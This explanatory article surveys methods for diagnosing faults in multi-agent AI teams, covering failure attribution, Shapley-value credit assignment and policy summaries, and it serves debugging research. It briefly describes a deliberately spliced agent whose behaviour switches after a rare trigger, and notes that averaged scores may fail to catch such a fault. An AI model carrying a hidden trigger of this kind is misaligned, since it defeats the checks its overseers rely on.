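# Post-hoc explanations of multi-agent AI systems and their use in debugging faulty agents

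## What is a post-hoc explanation of a multi-agent system?

A post-hoc explanation of a multi-agent system is an account of why a group of AI agents behaved as it did, produced after the agents have been trained or have acted. People usually need one when the system produces a wrong result and they have to find out which agent, or which exchange between agents, went wrong and what to change. The methods come partly from research on reinforcement learning and partly from work on debugging software built on large language models.

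*Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes a failure by a team of agents built with CrewAI, a framework in which language models with different roles work through a task together. The team had to find how often it snowed in Chicago on New Year's Eve from 2014 to 2023, and it failed. The agents had opened web pages that load their content dynamically, and the text they extracted did not contain the weather observations. When the researchers restarted the whole task without changing anything, the team answered 30%, which the benchmark's scoring program accepted. The team still had no observations, and its answer acknowledged that it was based on general historical patterns.

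Someone repairing this team would learn little from the first verdict ("wrong") and be misled by the second ("correct"). They need to know at which step the observations went missing, whether another tool could have fetched them, and why no later agent stopped or looked elsewhere. They also need to know whether a given change would help on similar questions in the future.

An *agent* is a program that observes its surroundings and chooses actions, which can include sending messages to other agents. Its *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that turns its observations into actions. A *multi-agent system* is two or more agents whose actions affect one another or a shared result, and a *trace* is the ordered record of one run, with its messages, actions, tool calls and results. A *failure* is a wrong outcome, and a *fault* is the defect in an agent or in the design that leads to it.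 The failure in the Chicago run is clear, but the fault could be a tool that cannot read dynamic pages or a workflow in which no agent is assigned to check that the evidence arrived. These two faults need different repairs.

### Trained teams and language-model teams

In multi-agent reinforcement learning, several agents act in a shared environment and adjust their policies by trial and error, based on the rewards they receive. In the typical set-up, agent *i* receives an observation *o<sub>i</sub>* at each time step, perhaps with a communication *c<sub>i</sub>*, and produces an action *a<sub>i</sub>* (Poupart, Beynier and Maudet, 2025, *Perspectives for Direct Interpretability in Multi-Agent Deep Reinforcement Learning*). During training, the algorithm sends back a gradient, which gives the direction in which to adjust the weights of that agent's network.

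Multi-agent systems differ in how centralised their training is. Centralised training treats the team as one large learner that works with the joint action (*a<sub>1</sub>*, …, *a<sub>N</sub>*) and the full state of the environment. In decentralised training, each agent learns from its own local observations, possibly with its own reward. A hybrid approach uses global information during training, but each agent later acts on local observations alone. These differences affect debugging. If a single network picks every action, it may not be useful to ask which agent was at fault, whereas with separate policies the investigator can at least inspect each network separately. In the hybrid case, the fault may arise because information used in training is unavailable when the agents run.

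A developer usually sets up a team of language-model agents by giving each one a role, instructions, some context and a set of tools. The run then proceeds through model calls and messages. Luan and colleagues studied three frameworks that organise the run differently. AG2 organises it as a conversation, CrewAI as a sequence or hierarchy of tasks, and Magentic-One around a central orchestrator that plans, delegates and replans.

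The messages are in ordinary language, so a person can read the trace much more easily than that of a trained team whose signals are mostly numbers. Reading it is still slow and uncertain. In *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts went through 184 failures, with logs of up to 130 steps, to name the responsible agent and step in each. Each expert spent between 23 and 31 hours on this and was unsure of 15 to 30% of their own annotations.

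### Explaining after the fact

The alternative to post-hoc explanation is to build a system that people can read, for instance by making the policy a decision tree. Poupart and colleagues argue that this suits teams of agents badly because such designs often perform worse, scale poorly and miss behaviour that emerges only from interaction. Post-hoc methods take the trained network as it is, but nobody has a correct explanation to compare the result with. Poupart and colleagues concede that familiar tools such as saliency maps, which highlight the parts of an input that most influenced a decision, have known shortcomings. An explanation can be clear and persuasive but lack *faithfulness*, meaning that it does not match what produced the behaviour.

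*Interpreting Agentic Systems* (Zhu, Gandhi and colleagues, 2026) argues that transparency should be a design requirement rather than an optional diagnostic added afterwards. This only partly applies to an engineer debugging a failed run, since the system already exists, but even post-hoc explanation depends on someone deciding in advance what the system will record. In *Where Do Multi-Agent Systems Fail?*, Han (2026) broke one rule at a time in small teams of language models and asked another language model to identify the broken rule. It identified 26% of the broken rules from the teams' public outputs and 63% from their internal records.

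Explanations also differ in how much behaviour they cover. Some cover a single decision, such as why an agent sent a particular message or turned left at a particular point. Others cover what an agent tends to do across many situations, and some faults are visible only at that scale. *ASQ-IT* (2023), which presents a tool for querying a trained agent's behaviour, created a faulty agent by splicing two trained agents into one, so that its behaviour changed after a trigger event. The fault was the switch between the two, and any single decision would probably look ordinary because it came from a normally trained agent.

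The individual run lies between these two scales. *From Features to Actions* (2026) argues that explanations of agents should account for the whole trajectory rather than the influence of input features on one prediction. Vineis, Veglianti and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining AI Agents Through Execution Traces*, build accounts of this kind by turning a long trace into a structured report that flags unsupported claims, unjustified actions and gaps in the evidence. Such a report would suit the Chicago failure, but one run cannot show whether the team fails on every dynamic page, which is a question about its overall behaviour.

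### From a failure to a checked repair

Zhang and colleagues describe ordinary practice as a loop in which developers evaluate the system, work out by hand which component failed, refine it and start again. It is useful to split this loop into smaller steps (detecting a failure, locating the fault, explaining it, repairing it and checking the repair) because each can go wrong on its own.

Faults can be hard to detect because a multi-agent system can still reach the correct answer. In one of Han's tasks, three source agents pass reports to an aggregator, which reaches a verdict, and a submitter then acts on it. Two independent reports, with a weight of two each, support the verdict BETA. Two more, with a weight of three each, support DELTA, but both are copies of one wire story, and the team's rules count such copies only once. BETA should therefore win by four to three. In one run, the step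 that admits evidence counted both copies, which put DELTA ahead by six to four. The team still answered BETA, because the aggregator's own instructions happened to repeat the rule and the aggregator merged the copies itself. The run was scored as a success, so anyone inspecting only failed runs would miss the fault. Across 72 controlled violations of the admission rule, the answer stayed correct in 43. These are constructed tasks, so the proportion is weak evidence about deployed systems.

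Once a failure is known, the next step is to find where it started. *AgentTrace* (2026) notes that errors in deployed multi-agent systems often surface far downstream of their root cause, after several agents have acted on a corrupted assumption. Identifying the agent and the step responsible is called *failure attribution*. The failure must then be explained. If the search ends at the agent that read the web pages, for example, the defect could be in its instructions, its tool or the request it received. As Han points out, a wrong diagnosis leads to the wrong repair. In practice, people probably alternate between locating and explaining. The developers interviewed for *DiLLS* (2026), a tool that summarises agent behaviour in layers, typically tried to get an overall picture of the run before they searched for the behaviour that caused the failure.

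Checking a repair is the easiest step to skip. Luan and colleagues repeated each of 54 successful runs three times with the same configuration. Of the 162 repeats, 85 failed, even with the language model's temperature set to zero, which should make its output least random. Since results vary this much when nothing has been changed, one success after a repair is weak evidence that the repair had any effect. To test a repair, they restart the system, replay the recorded results up to a chosen step, make the change there and let the rest run live. A deliberate change to an agent, action or message, made to see what follows, is called an *intervention*. *DoVer* (2025) uses interventions to confirm or refute a suspected fault, so they can help locate faults as well as check repairs.

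The main families of methods fit roughly into this sequence as follows, though several serve more than one purpose.

| Step | Methods that mainly serve it |
|---|---|
| Detect the failure | Scoring of outcomes; checks of internal records against the team's rules; summaries and queries of what trained agents do |
| Locate the fault | Contribution scores such as Shapley values (an agent's average added value over all the orders in which a team could be assembled); formal definitions of blame; language models that read the log; comparison of runs; graphs of which step depended on which |
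| Explain it | Inspection of trained networks; structured reports on a trace; counterfactuals, which state what would have happened had one thing been different |
| Repair it | Changes to a prompt, tool, message, rule or policy, guided by the diagnosis |
| Check the repair | Replay from a fixed point; interventions with a comparison run |

### Why explanations of the agents may not explain the team

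Many of the tools for explaining neural networks were made for one model and one prediction. Zhu and colleagues argue that applying them to each agent in turn and combining the results does not work, partly because the explanations take different forms. A saliency map highlights pixels, attention weights highlight words, and an execution log lists actions. Without a common scale, an investigator cannot tell whether looking at the wrong thing mattered more than calling the wrong tool.

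Another difficulty is that an error may become visible only several steps after it occurs. In their illustration, an error of perception at step *t* narrows the reasoning at *t* + 2, influences the choice of tool at *t* + 4 and causes a visible failure only at *t* + 7. Each step may have a good local explanation given what came before it, but none of those explanations accounts for the whole run. When a deployed system serves many users at once, a single incident can also come with thousands of component-level explanations from overlapping requests. *From Models to Systems* (Roth, Edwards and colleagues, 2026), a survey of explainability for language models that use tools, likewise calls for explanations of the system over explanations of the single model.

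Errors also change form as they pass between agents. A page that fails to load can lead to a missing figure, then an estimate, then a confident claim in the final answer, and the agent that wrote the claim may have handled its input normally. A later action may also make up for an earlier error, which is why one expert in the *DiLLS* interviews warned against judging an agent's action in isolation.

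Adaptation causes a different problem, especially in trained teams. Each agent learns in response to the others' current behavior, so its policy may make sense only alongside theirs. A robot that waits at a doorway looks defective until one sees that its partner always rushes through. If two robots with this cautious policy meet at a doorway, neither gets in. *The Ineliminable Anchor* (2026), drawing on older work on accidents, states more generally that interactions among controllers can cause an accident even when every component works as designed.

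Some evidence suggests that organisational faults are common in language-model teams. *Why Do Multi-Agent LLM Systems Fail?* (Cemri et al., 2025) sorts failures into 14 types under three headings: system design, misalignment between agents, and task verification. None of the headings is simply "a weak agent". However, people and language models assigned these types by labelling traces, and labelling a trace does not test what caused the failure.

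Zhu and colleagues offer a conceptual argument but no experiment. Their argument can be tried out on an experiment by Nechepurenko and Shuvalov (2026), reported in *Coordination as an Architectural Layer for LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*. They had one language model forecast 100 questions from the betting site Polymarket. They kept the tools and prompt template the same and varied only how the agents coordinated. One question was whether Renate Reinsve would get a Best Actress nomination. The market put her chances at 87%, and she was nominated. Four of the five arrangements gave between 83% and 87%. The fifth, which pushes the agents towards a consensus, gave 35%, and its agents had converged on that number from varied starting points.

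If we explain the 35% agent by agent, the account of each agent's final forecast would probably cite the numbers it had received from the others. Giving weight to those numbers is reasonable, so no agent stands out as faulty. Comparing the arrangements is more informative because it points to the coordination rule.

This case is still thin evidence. It is one of the three questions on which the arrangements disagreed most. Over the whole set, no two arrangements differed significantly in paired tests, even before correction for the number of comparisons. Some of the gap may also be chance, given how much unchanged teams varied in Luan and colleagues' repeats. A fairer test would run the same question many times under each rule.

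Even at face value, the example suggests only that explanations of the agents are incomplete if they leave out the messages and the rule that governs them. This is weaker than the claim by Zhu and colleagues that a system's behaviour cannot be reduced to the sum of its component explanations. Adding the messages and the rule may often be enough. In Han's BETA run, the public transcript could not show whether the admission step had worked, but one internal log did. So for language-model teams, much of the gap seems to come from missing records of interactions, which a developer can add. It is less clear whether this applies to teams trained together by reinforcement learning, because much of their coordination may be encoded in the network weights and there may be no messages to log.

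## How much does each agent contribute to the team's result?

An investigator can run a team with some of its agents removed and compare the scores. If the score falls sharply without agent A but barely changes without agent B, then A matters more to the result. The investigator doesn't need to look inside the agents' networks or read their messages, which a team trained by reinforcement learning may not have. The method requires only a team score and a way to remove agents, so it also works for language-model teams.

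The simplest way to measure an agent's contribution is a *leave-one-out* comparison, which subtracts the team's result without that agent from the full team's result. This can miss the contributions of redundant agents. If two agents can each do the same essential job, removing either one alone doesn't change the result, so both get a score of zero. The Shapley value, which Lloyd Shapley proposed in 1953 for dividing a shared payout among the players of a cooperative game, addresses this by also counting what each agent adds to smaller teams.

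### The Shapley value

Let *N* be the set of all *n* agents, and let *v*(*S*) be the score that a subset *S* of them, called a coalition, achieves without the others. An empty team scores zero. The Shapley value of agent *i* is

φ<sub>i</sub> = Σ<sub>S ⊆ N∖{i}</sub> [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] × [ v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) ]

The last bracket is the agent's marginal contribution, the rise in the score when *i* joins a coalition *S*. The sum runs over every coalition that lacks *i*. If the agents join the team one at a time in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the members of *S* arrive before *i*. Those members can arrive in |*S*|! orders, the agents after *i* can follow in (*n* − |*S*| − 1)! orders, and all *n* agents can arrive in *n*! orders. The Shapley value is therefore the agent's marginal contribution on arrival, averaged over all orders.

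The values of all the agents add up to the full team's score. Interchangeable agents get equal values, and an agent that never changes the score gets zero. If the score is the sum of two scores, each agent's value is the sum of its values for those two scores. No other rule has all these properties.

Suppose agents A and B do the same job, and C improves on whatever either of them produces. A or B alone scores 60, and so do the two together. C alone scores 0, but any team with C and at least one of the others scores 90. A adds 60 if it joins first, 90 if only C has joined before it, and nothing if B has already joined. Over the six possible joining orders, A adds 35 on average, and so does B. C adds nothing if it joins first and 30 otherwise, which averages 20.

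Now suppose B breaks. B alone, and B with C, score 0, while every team that includes A scores what it did before.

| | A | B | C | Full team's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapley values, B working | 35 | 35 | 20 | 90 |
| Leave-one-out, B working | 0 | 0 | 30 | 90 |
| Shapley values, B broken | 75 | 0 | 15 | 90 |
| Leave-one-out, B broken | 90 | 0 | 30 | 90 |

The team still scores 90, so a developer who watches only that score has no reason to suspect a problem. The Shapley values, however, have changed a lot, and B's has dropped from 35 to 0. The leave-one-out scores also change, because A has become indispensable, but B's leave-one-out score is 0 both before and after.

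C's value fell from 20 to 15 although C had not changed, so a change in an agent's value does not imply a change in the agent. The information about B came from the runs without A. A developer who thought of testing B and C without A would have found the fault directly. The Shapley calculation is a systematic way of running such tests when nobody knows which one to run.

The same calculations apply to harm. *MeClear* (2026), which studies a single agent's stored memories rather than teammates, gives an example with two bad memories, either of which alone causes a penalty Δ. Removing one leaves the penalty in place, so leave-one-out scores both at zero. When the memories are added in random order, each has a half chance of coming first and triggering the penalty, so each has a Shapley value of −Δ/2. Two agents that pass on the same false figure would probably produce the same pattern.

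### Estimating the values by sampling

A team of *n* agents has 2<sup>n</sup> possible coalitions, or 8 for three agents and about a million for twenty. *Efficiently Quantifying Individual Agent Importance in Cooperative MARL* (Mahjoub, de Kock and colleagues, 2023) reports that calculating Shapley values for a single time step with 20 agents took about two hours. Randomness in the environment adds to the computation, because each coalition needs many runs before its average score is stable.

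Heuillet, Couthouis and Díaz-Rodríguez (2021), in *Collective eXplainable AI*, estimate the values from a random sample of coalitions instead. Their procedure for one agent is as follows:

1. Draw a random coalition that includes the agent.
2. Play one episode (a complete game) with that coalition, while substitute actions stand in for everyone outside it, and record the team's reward.
3. Take the agent out of the coalition, play another episode and record the reward again.
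4. Subtract the second reward from the first.
5. Repeat this *M* times and average the differences.

The third step of the paper's printed algorithm contains an error: it constructs the coalition without the agent but then runs the coalition with the agent a second time. Anyone who implemented it literally would compare a team with itself and get values near zero. The equation in the paper is correct and the reported values are mostly far from zero, so the experiments presumably used the correct version.

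The algorithm also leaves the drawing of coalitions to a helper function, and how that function draws them determines which value the algorithm computes. Putting the agents in random order and taking those that come before *i* gives the Shapley value. Making every subset equally likely gives the Banzhaf value, which does not add up to the team's score. In the example with B working, the Banzhaf values would be 37.5 for A, 37.5 for B and 22.5 for C, a total of 97.5, while the team's score is 90.

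The procedure takes 2*M* episodes per agent, so the total number of episodes grows in proportion to the size of the team instead of doubling with each new member. It is still slow. Heuillet and colleagues report that analysing five agents in a simple grid game on a six-core desktop processor took about 1 hour with *M* = 100, 5 hours with *M* = 500 and 10 hours with *M* = 1,000.

### What the 2021 experiments found

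In Heuillet and colleagues' first environment, three predators chase a faster prey (1.3 against 1.0), and all the predators receive the same reward. Because training results vary, they trained five separate models and counted catches over 2,000 episodes for each. Although the predators had identical settings, after training some caught the prey much more often than others. The ranking by Shapley value matched the ranking by catches. The sampled Shapley values differed from the exact ones by 5% on average.

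They then gave the predators speeds of 0.2, 0.8 and 2.0. The values again ranked the predators in the same order as their catches, from fastest to slowest. When they varied the speed of one predator, its value rose with its speed. The slow predator is the closest thing in the study to a deliberately faulty agent, and the method correctly ranked it last. Catches are an imperfect measure of contribution, though, because a predator can help by cornering the prey for a teammate without catching anything itself.

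In this second experiment, sampled values differed from exact values by 8% for the medium and fast predators but by 53% for the slow one. Heuillet and colleagues explain that the slow predator's values were close to zero, so a small absolute difference became a large percentage. This explanation is fair, but near-zero values matter most to someone debugging the team. A developer would need the uncertainty in units of reward to tell a useless agent from a slightly harmful one.

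The comparison also comes from teams too small to need the approximation. With *M* = 1,000, sampling takes 6,000 episodes for three predators, while running all eight coalitions 1,000 times each, as Heuillet and colleagues did for their exact values, takes 8,000. Sampling would save far more episodes with twenty agents, but they had no exact values to check against for a team of that size.

The most useful result for debugging comes from Harvest, a game in which agents pick apples from shared trees, and a tree stops producing once all its apples are gone. With the default six agents, five had nearly equal values and the sixth (Agent 5, as numbering starts at zero) had a value close to zero. In replays, it wandered without picking any apples and sometimes bumped into the edge of the map, which lowers the reward. Heuillet and colleagues removed it from the map and ran the same trained model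 again. The team's reward stayed at around 450, and the other agents' values hardly changed.

The score singled out one agent, the replay showed what it was doing, and removing it confirmed that the team could do without it. These results do not explain why the agent never learned to pick apples. Heuillet and colleagues suspect that the map is too small for six agents and suggest that training only five might work equally well. They removed an agent from a trained team but did not train a new team of five, so they did not test this.

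They also calculated Shapley values at intervals while the Harvest team was training. At episode 2,000, the rewards became less equal although the team's performance did not fall, and the Shapley values showed that Agent 3 was lagging behind the others. A developer could use these repeated calculations to find which agent began to go wrong and roughly when.

### What takes the place of an absent agent

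Few simulators allow an agent to be removed partway through a game, so its actions have to be replaced instead. Heuillet and colleagues tried three substitutes: no action, random actions, and the actions of another agent in the coalition. In Harvest, the contribution values calculated with no action differed from those calculated with a teammate's actions by 73.1 units of reward on average, while those calculated with random actions differed by 20.5. For comparison, an equal split of the team's 450 units among six agents would give each of them 75.

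A badly chosen substitute for an absent agent does damage. An agent that moves at random can strip a tree or run into the border, and these losses affect most of the coalitions in the sample. Heuillet and colleagues therefore prefer a substitute that takes no action, where the game allows it. But Mahjoub and colleagues point out that a motionless agent can still block the others and still appears in their observations, and that some simulators don't offer a no-action option. In a driving simulator, a car that stops in its lane would be a very poor substitute for an absent car.

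These substitutes measure different things, and none is simply the correct one. *Marginal-Contribution Policy Gradients under Filtered Feedback for Multi-Agent LLMs* (Ben-Gal and Tong, 2026) adds another option, which is to average over what the agent usually does. This works for every system, including pipelines that fail without an intermediate agent. Its serious drawback for debugging is that it can reveal an unusually bad output but not an agent that is always bad. The agent's outputs are compared with their own average, so even a consistently bad agent has a mean contribution of exactly zero.

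Even with a good substitute, a coalition with several members missing may put the rest in situations that never came up in training. If the cautious robot's partner in the doorway example is frozen, the robot may wait forever, and the partner will get credit for the whole task. Some of that credit reflects the robot's inability to cope with a frozen partner, a weakness that may never matter in use.

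The Shapley value is particularly sensitive to how a team behaves outside its training conditions, because it gives equal total weight to every coalition size. In a team of six, half the weight falls on comparisons in which at least three agents are absent from both sides. Leave-one-out stays much closer to training conditions because it removes only one agent at a time, but it gives too little credit to agents that can substitute for one another. A developer could reasonably calculate both measures and investigate the agents on which they disagree.

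### What the values leave open

Heuillet and colleagues say that their values cannot explain a single episode or action. The values are averages over many games, and two games can differ for reasons unrelated to the agent. An occasional fault may therefore not show up in the average. The agent in *ASQ-IT* that switched behaviour after a trigger could still have a good value if the trigger was rare.

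An average also hides how the agents depend on one another. Ben-Gal and Tong prove that one fixed number per agent can account for the score of every coalition only if the agents never interact. In the earlier example, A and B each score 60 alone, so fixed numbers would predict 120 for the pair, but the pair scores 60. A developer cannot tell from the values 35, 35 and 20 that A and B are substitutes for each other. The developer needs the scores of the individual coalitions to see this, so they are worth keeping, and the calculation already produces them.

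The biggest difficulty for debugging is that a low value doesn't always indicate a fault. Agent 5 in Harvest had a low value because it was idle, and B had a value of zero because it was broken. But redundant agents can also have low values even when they all work well. If any one of ten agents can do a job worth 60, each gets 6. An agent may even have a low value because it is doing what the team needs. Mahjoub and colleagues discuss a StarCraft scenario in which the best known strategy requires some soldiers to die early, after which they contribute nothing for the rest of the battle.

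Telling these cases apart requires evidence beyond the value itself. In the example, the drop from 35 to 0 suggested a fault, so values from an earlier, healthy version of the team would be useful for comparison. Running the suspected agent without its possible substitutes can show whether it is redundant or broken, and replays can show whether it is doing anything at all.

The method helps little when a fault does not belong to any agent. If the CrewAI team from the Chicago example had no tool that could read dynamic pages, every coalition of its agents would lack the observations. A scoring program that required evidence would give every coalition zero, so every agent's Shapley value would also be zero. The method only divides up the difference that the agents' presence makes to the score, so it does not show that a tool or a checker is missing.

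### Importance at particular moments

Later work on trained teams tries to measure when an agent mattered, as well as how much. The Agent Importance score of Mahjoub and colleagues uses a leave-one-out comparison at each time step. The program copies the environment once per agent, and in each copy one agent does nothing for that step while the others act as planned. The difference between the real reward and the reward in the copy is that agent's score for the step, and the average over all steps is its overall importance. The number of comparisons grows only linearly with the number of agents.

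In two environments, these scores correlated strongly with the Shapley values and with the agents' individual rewards, which the environments record but the agents never see. The scores matched the ranking by individual reward somewhat less reliably than the Shapley values did. In a foraging game with agents of fixed skill levels 1, 2 and 3, the scores ranked the agents correctly.

Mahjoub and colleagues then used the scores to investigate why a simple training algorithm (MAA2C) had beaten a usually stronger one (MAPPO) in earlier benchmarks on the foraging game. The agents trained with MAA2C ended up with more equal importance scores. When agents did not share network weights, a few of them dominated and the team did worse. Skill levels in this game change at random between episodes, so agents in a good team should contribute roughly equally over time. The uneven scores are a plausible sign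 of what went wrong, but both comparisons come from single training runs, and uneven contributions could just as easily be a result of poor learning as its cause.

The method compares only the rewards of the current step, so a football pass that leads to a goal ten steps later gets no credit. *Understanding Individual Agent Importance in Multi-Agent System via Counterfactual Reasoning* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2024) addresses this with a method called EMAI. It trains a second set of policies, one per agent, that choose at every step whether to replace that agent's action with a random one. Training rewards these policies for randomising as many actions as they can while keeping the total reward of the episode close to its usual level. If a policy rarely randomises its agent's actions in a given situation, the team depends on that agent there.

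Chen and colleagues tested EMAI on seven tasks from StarCraft, football and navigation. At each step they randomised the action of the agent that a method ranked as most important, and compared the change in the team's reward with the change from randomising the action of an agent picked at random. EMAI scored 11% to 118% higher than three other methods. In the largest task, with 27 agents, the other methods did about as well as picking agents at random, or worse. These results are good evidence that EMAI finds the agents whose random actions affect the reward, but it is trained to do this, so the test somewhat favours it.

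It is less clear that importance in this sense helps to find faults. Chen and colleagues define it by the size of the change in reward, regardless of direction, so an agent that lowers the team's reward can be as important as one that raises it. In a study with 36 people, 75% thought EMAI's explanations matched human intuition better than the alternatives and 58% considered them helpful for identifying flaws in strategy, but these figures are opinions, not counts of flaws found. Chen and colleagues also replaced the most important agent's actions with actions from similar situations in high-scoring episodes. The average reward rose in all seven tasks, although in two of them the spread of the results was larger than the gain. Importance scores can evidently show where a better action would raise the reward, but this does not establish that the agent at that point is defective.

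### Attribution in language-model teams

Shapley values can also describe a single run if the "players" are individual actions instead of agents. Tang, Mei and colleagues (2026) do this in *Interpreting Emergent Extreme Events in Multi-Agent Systems* for simulated economies, markets and social networks whose members are language models. They start with a run that ended in an extreme event, such as a market crash, and divide the final level of risk among all the actions that preceded the event. To score a coalition of actions, they rerun the simulation with those actions fixed and replace all the others with actions that experts have marked as safe. They then add up the actions' Shapley values by agent, time step or type of behaviour to find which contributed most to the risk.

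Four agents acting over five time steps take 20 actions, few enough to calculate exact scores. A sample size of 1,000 gave scores very close to these (a cosine similarity above 0.99, where 1 means identical proportions), but with a sample size of 10 the similarity fell as low as 0.66 in the market simulation. In the simulated economy, most of the risk had often built up long before the event, so an investigator who looked only at the last few steps would have missed its origin.

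This partly answers the objection that Shapley values cannot explain an episode or an action, but it requires new assumptions. Somebody has to decide which actions count as safe, and a different choice would give different scores. The simulation also replays the remaining actions unchanged, so the other agents cannot react to the change. If an alarming message sets off a panic, replacing the message leaves the other agents' panicked trades in place, and the message may get too little of the blame. Simulating what would have followed from a different action is a separate problem.

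The randomness that Luan and colleagues saw in unchanged teams means that measuring an agent's contribution takes many reruns. When a team succeeds about half the time, the difference between one run with an agent and one run without it is mostly noise. Estimating one agent's contribution to within ten percentage points in a single comparison would take roughly 200 pairs of runs.

Jiang, Zhu and Zhu (2026), in *Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems*, assign credit without rerunning the system. They first identify the items in the final answer that earn points under a scoring rubric. A language model then works backwards through the trace to find which agents introduced, preserved or transformed the content behind each item. The method uses this to find the smallest groups of agents that would have been enough to support the item, and divides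 its points with the Shapley formula. In one example, agent B finds the key evidence, agent C rewrites it, and agent E writes the answer directly from B's version. B and E each get half of the points, and C gets none because the answer did not need the rewrite.

They compared this with exact Shapley values on 50 medical questions, using three agents that worked on separate parts of each question.

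| Method | Rank correlation with exact Shapley values | Total error | Model calls per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact Shapley calculation | 1.000 | 0 | 95.9 |
| Leave-one-out | 0.575 | 15.08 | 54.8 |
| A language model judging the whole trace | 0.479 | 12.90 | 13.7 |
| Method of Jiang and colleagues | 0.814 | 6.61 | 13.7 |

This is a good result given the resources used, but Jiang and colleagues built the workflow so that the agents did not interact, because their theory guarantees agreement with the Shapley value only under conditions of that kind. In one recurring error, the language model misread the trace and missed that either of two parallel paths could have produced the same item, which is another case of the redundancy problem. The method also gives credit only for content that is present, so an agent that should have fetched the snowfall records but didn't would look the same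 as an agent with no part in the task.

In a second experiment, Jiang and colleagues planted false statements in the output of one agent at a time, in four more complex workflows. Corrupting agents with higher contribution scores generally hurt the result more, with an average rank correlation of 0.87 for medium and strong corruption and 0.61 for weak corruption. But some agents that added little content had enough control over the workflow to make it fail when their output was corrupted. A router that only passes questions on to specialists might be such an agent, and a developer who debugged the system by checking the highest contributors first would get to it last.

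Very large populations raise the question of which agents to include. *Attributing Emergence in Million-Agent Systems* (2026) uses a continuous relative of the Shapley value, calculated from a formula that links measured features of each agent to a collective outcome, so it needs no reruns. The researchers applied it to 1.67 million users of the social network Bluesky. For one topic, the 10% of users with the most followers accounted for 24% of the activity measure. In samples of 100 drawn from the most visible users, as might happen in a small study, the same group accounted for 48%. The researchers state that a large share does not show that the agent caused the outcome in the counterfactual sense, since their calculation never removes an agent and reruns the system.

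## What can summaries, queries and network inspection show about trained agents?

The Shapley values in Harvest singled out Agent 5, but replays were needed to see what the agent was doing. Replays are a slow way to learn what a team does, and someone who watches ten of them will probably miss behaviour that occurs in one run out of fifty. A *policy summary* condenses many runs into a chart or graph that a person can read quickly. Queries let the person ask about a particular behaviour, such as when an agent helps a teammate. Other methods inspect the numbers inside the agents' networks, which summaries and queries do not examine.

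### Turning many runs into one graph

Topin and Veloso (2019), in *Generation of Policy-Level Explanations for Reinforcement Learning*, summarised a single trained agent as a graph. Its nodes are groups of similar situations, and its links show how likely the agent is to move from one group to another. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2022), in *Toward Policy Explanations for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, built such graphs for teams of agents.

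One of their examples has a drone and two ground vehicles on a small grid. Rescuing the victim takes the drone and one ground vehicle, removing an obstacle takes both ground vehicles, and any of the three can fight the fire. The graph is built as follows:

1. The user lists yes-or-no features. Here there are six: whether an agent has detected each of the three tasks, and whether it has completed each of them.
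2. The program runs the trained team many times and records the joint state, the joint action and the next joint state at every step.
3. It replaces each agent's detailed state with the answers to the six questions. Detailed states with the same answers merge into one abstract state.
4. It counts how often each transition between abstract states occurred and turns the counts into probabilities.

Six binary features for each of three agents allow 2<sup>18</sup>, or 262,144, joint abstract states. The trained team reached only 63 of these states, with 577 transitions between them.

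Nobody can take in 63 states at a glance, so the program finds the most probable path from the start to the completion of all tasks. A path's probability is the product of its transition probabilities *T*. If each transition has the length −log *T*, the most probable path is the shortest one, and a standard route-finding algorithm can find it. The program then keeps only the steps at which an agent completes a task. In the example, this reduces a path of eight states to three entries: the drone and one ground vehicle rescue the victim, the two ground vehicles remove the obstacle, and the drone fights the fire.

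A developer could use such a chart to spot a fault that affects nearly every run, such as a team that always leaves the victim until last. An occasional fault would not appear, because the chart shows only the most probable behaviour. Boggess and colleagues guarantee that every transition in the graph occurred at least once, but the most probable path may not match any single run, because it can join the beginning of one run to the end of another.

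### Asking when, why not and in what order

The program can use the same graph to answer questions such as "when does the drone rescue the victim?" It first separates the abstract states in which the team took that action from those in which it did not. The Quine–McCluskey algorithm, a standard method for simplifying logical formulas, then finds a short formula that is true of the first group and false of the second, and a template turns the formula into a sentence. A typical answer is that robot III rescues the victim when it and at least one of the other two robots have detected the victim. To answer "why not?" questions, the program compares the situation the user asks about with the states in which the team did act. It might explain, for example, that two robots left an obstacle alone because neither had detected it.

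The search for a formula becomes very slow as agents and features multiply, so Boggess and colleagues added a filter that uses knowledge of the task to keep only the relevant agents, features and joint actions. In a warehouse with 19 agents, the filtered program answered a "when" query in about four seconds, while the unfiltered one had not finished after an hour. In their study of 116 people, participants averaged 5.2 correct responses to 6 questions about the robots when given filtered answers, compared with 2.3 when given unfiltered ones.

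For debugging, however, the filter has a serious drawback. It contains the rule that a rescue takes a drone and a ground vehicle, so the program counts a state as a rescue only if both act. If a faulty drone keeps trying to rescue the victim alone, the filtered answer leaves out those attempts. The unfiltered answer would include them, so a developer who suspects a fault in cooperation should look at both answers if the team is small enough.

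Some questions concern a whole sequence of tasks. Boggess, Kraus and Feng (2023), in *Explainable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Temporal Queries*, work through an example with three robots whose usual plan is this:

| | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robot I | – | Obstacle | Victim |
| Robot II | Fire | Obstacle | – |
| Robot III | Fire | – | Victim |

A user asks why the team doesn't follow a different plan, in which robots I and II remove the obstacle (τ<sub>1</sub>), robot I rescues the victim alone (τ<sub>2</sub>), and robots II and III fight the fire (τ<sub>3</sub>). The program writes the plan as a formula:

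P<sub>>0</sub>[ ◇(τ<sub>1</sub> ∧ ◇(τ<sub>2</sub> ∧ ◇τ<sub>3</sub>)) ]

The symbol ◇ means "eventually", and the whole formula means that there is a non-zero probability of a run in which the three tasks happen in this order. The program checks every path through the graph and finds none that fits. Since the graph contains only sampled behaviour, it then runs the team some more. It starts from the states that match the plan furthest, and among those it prefers the ones it has sampled least. If the plan still doesn't appear, the program looks for reasons:

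1. The plan fails at its first task. In the graph, robots I and II remove the obstacle only after robots II and III have fought the fire. The program reports that the fire must come first and corrects the plan.
2. The corrected plan fails at the rescue. Robot I rescues the victim only together with robot III. The program reports that robot I needs robot III's help and adds robot III to the plan.
3. The plan now matches a path in the graph, so the program stops.

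The answers identify a missing precondition and a missing teammate, so a developer who has seen robot I standing idle beside the victim would know to check whether the fire is out and where robot III is.

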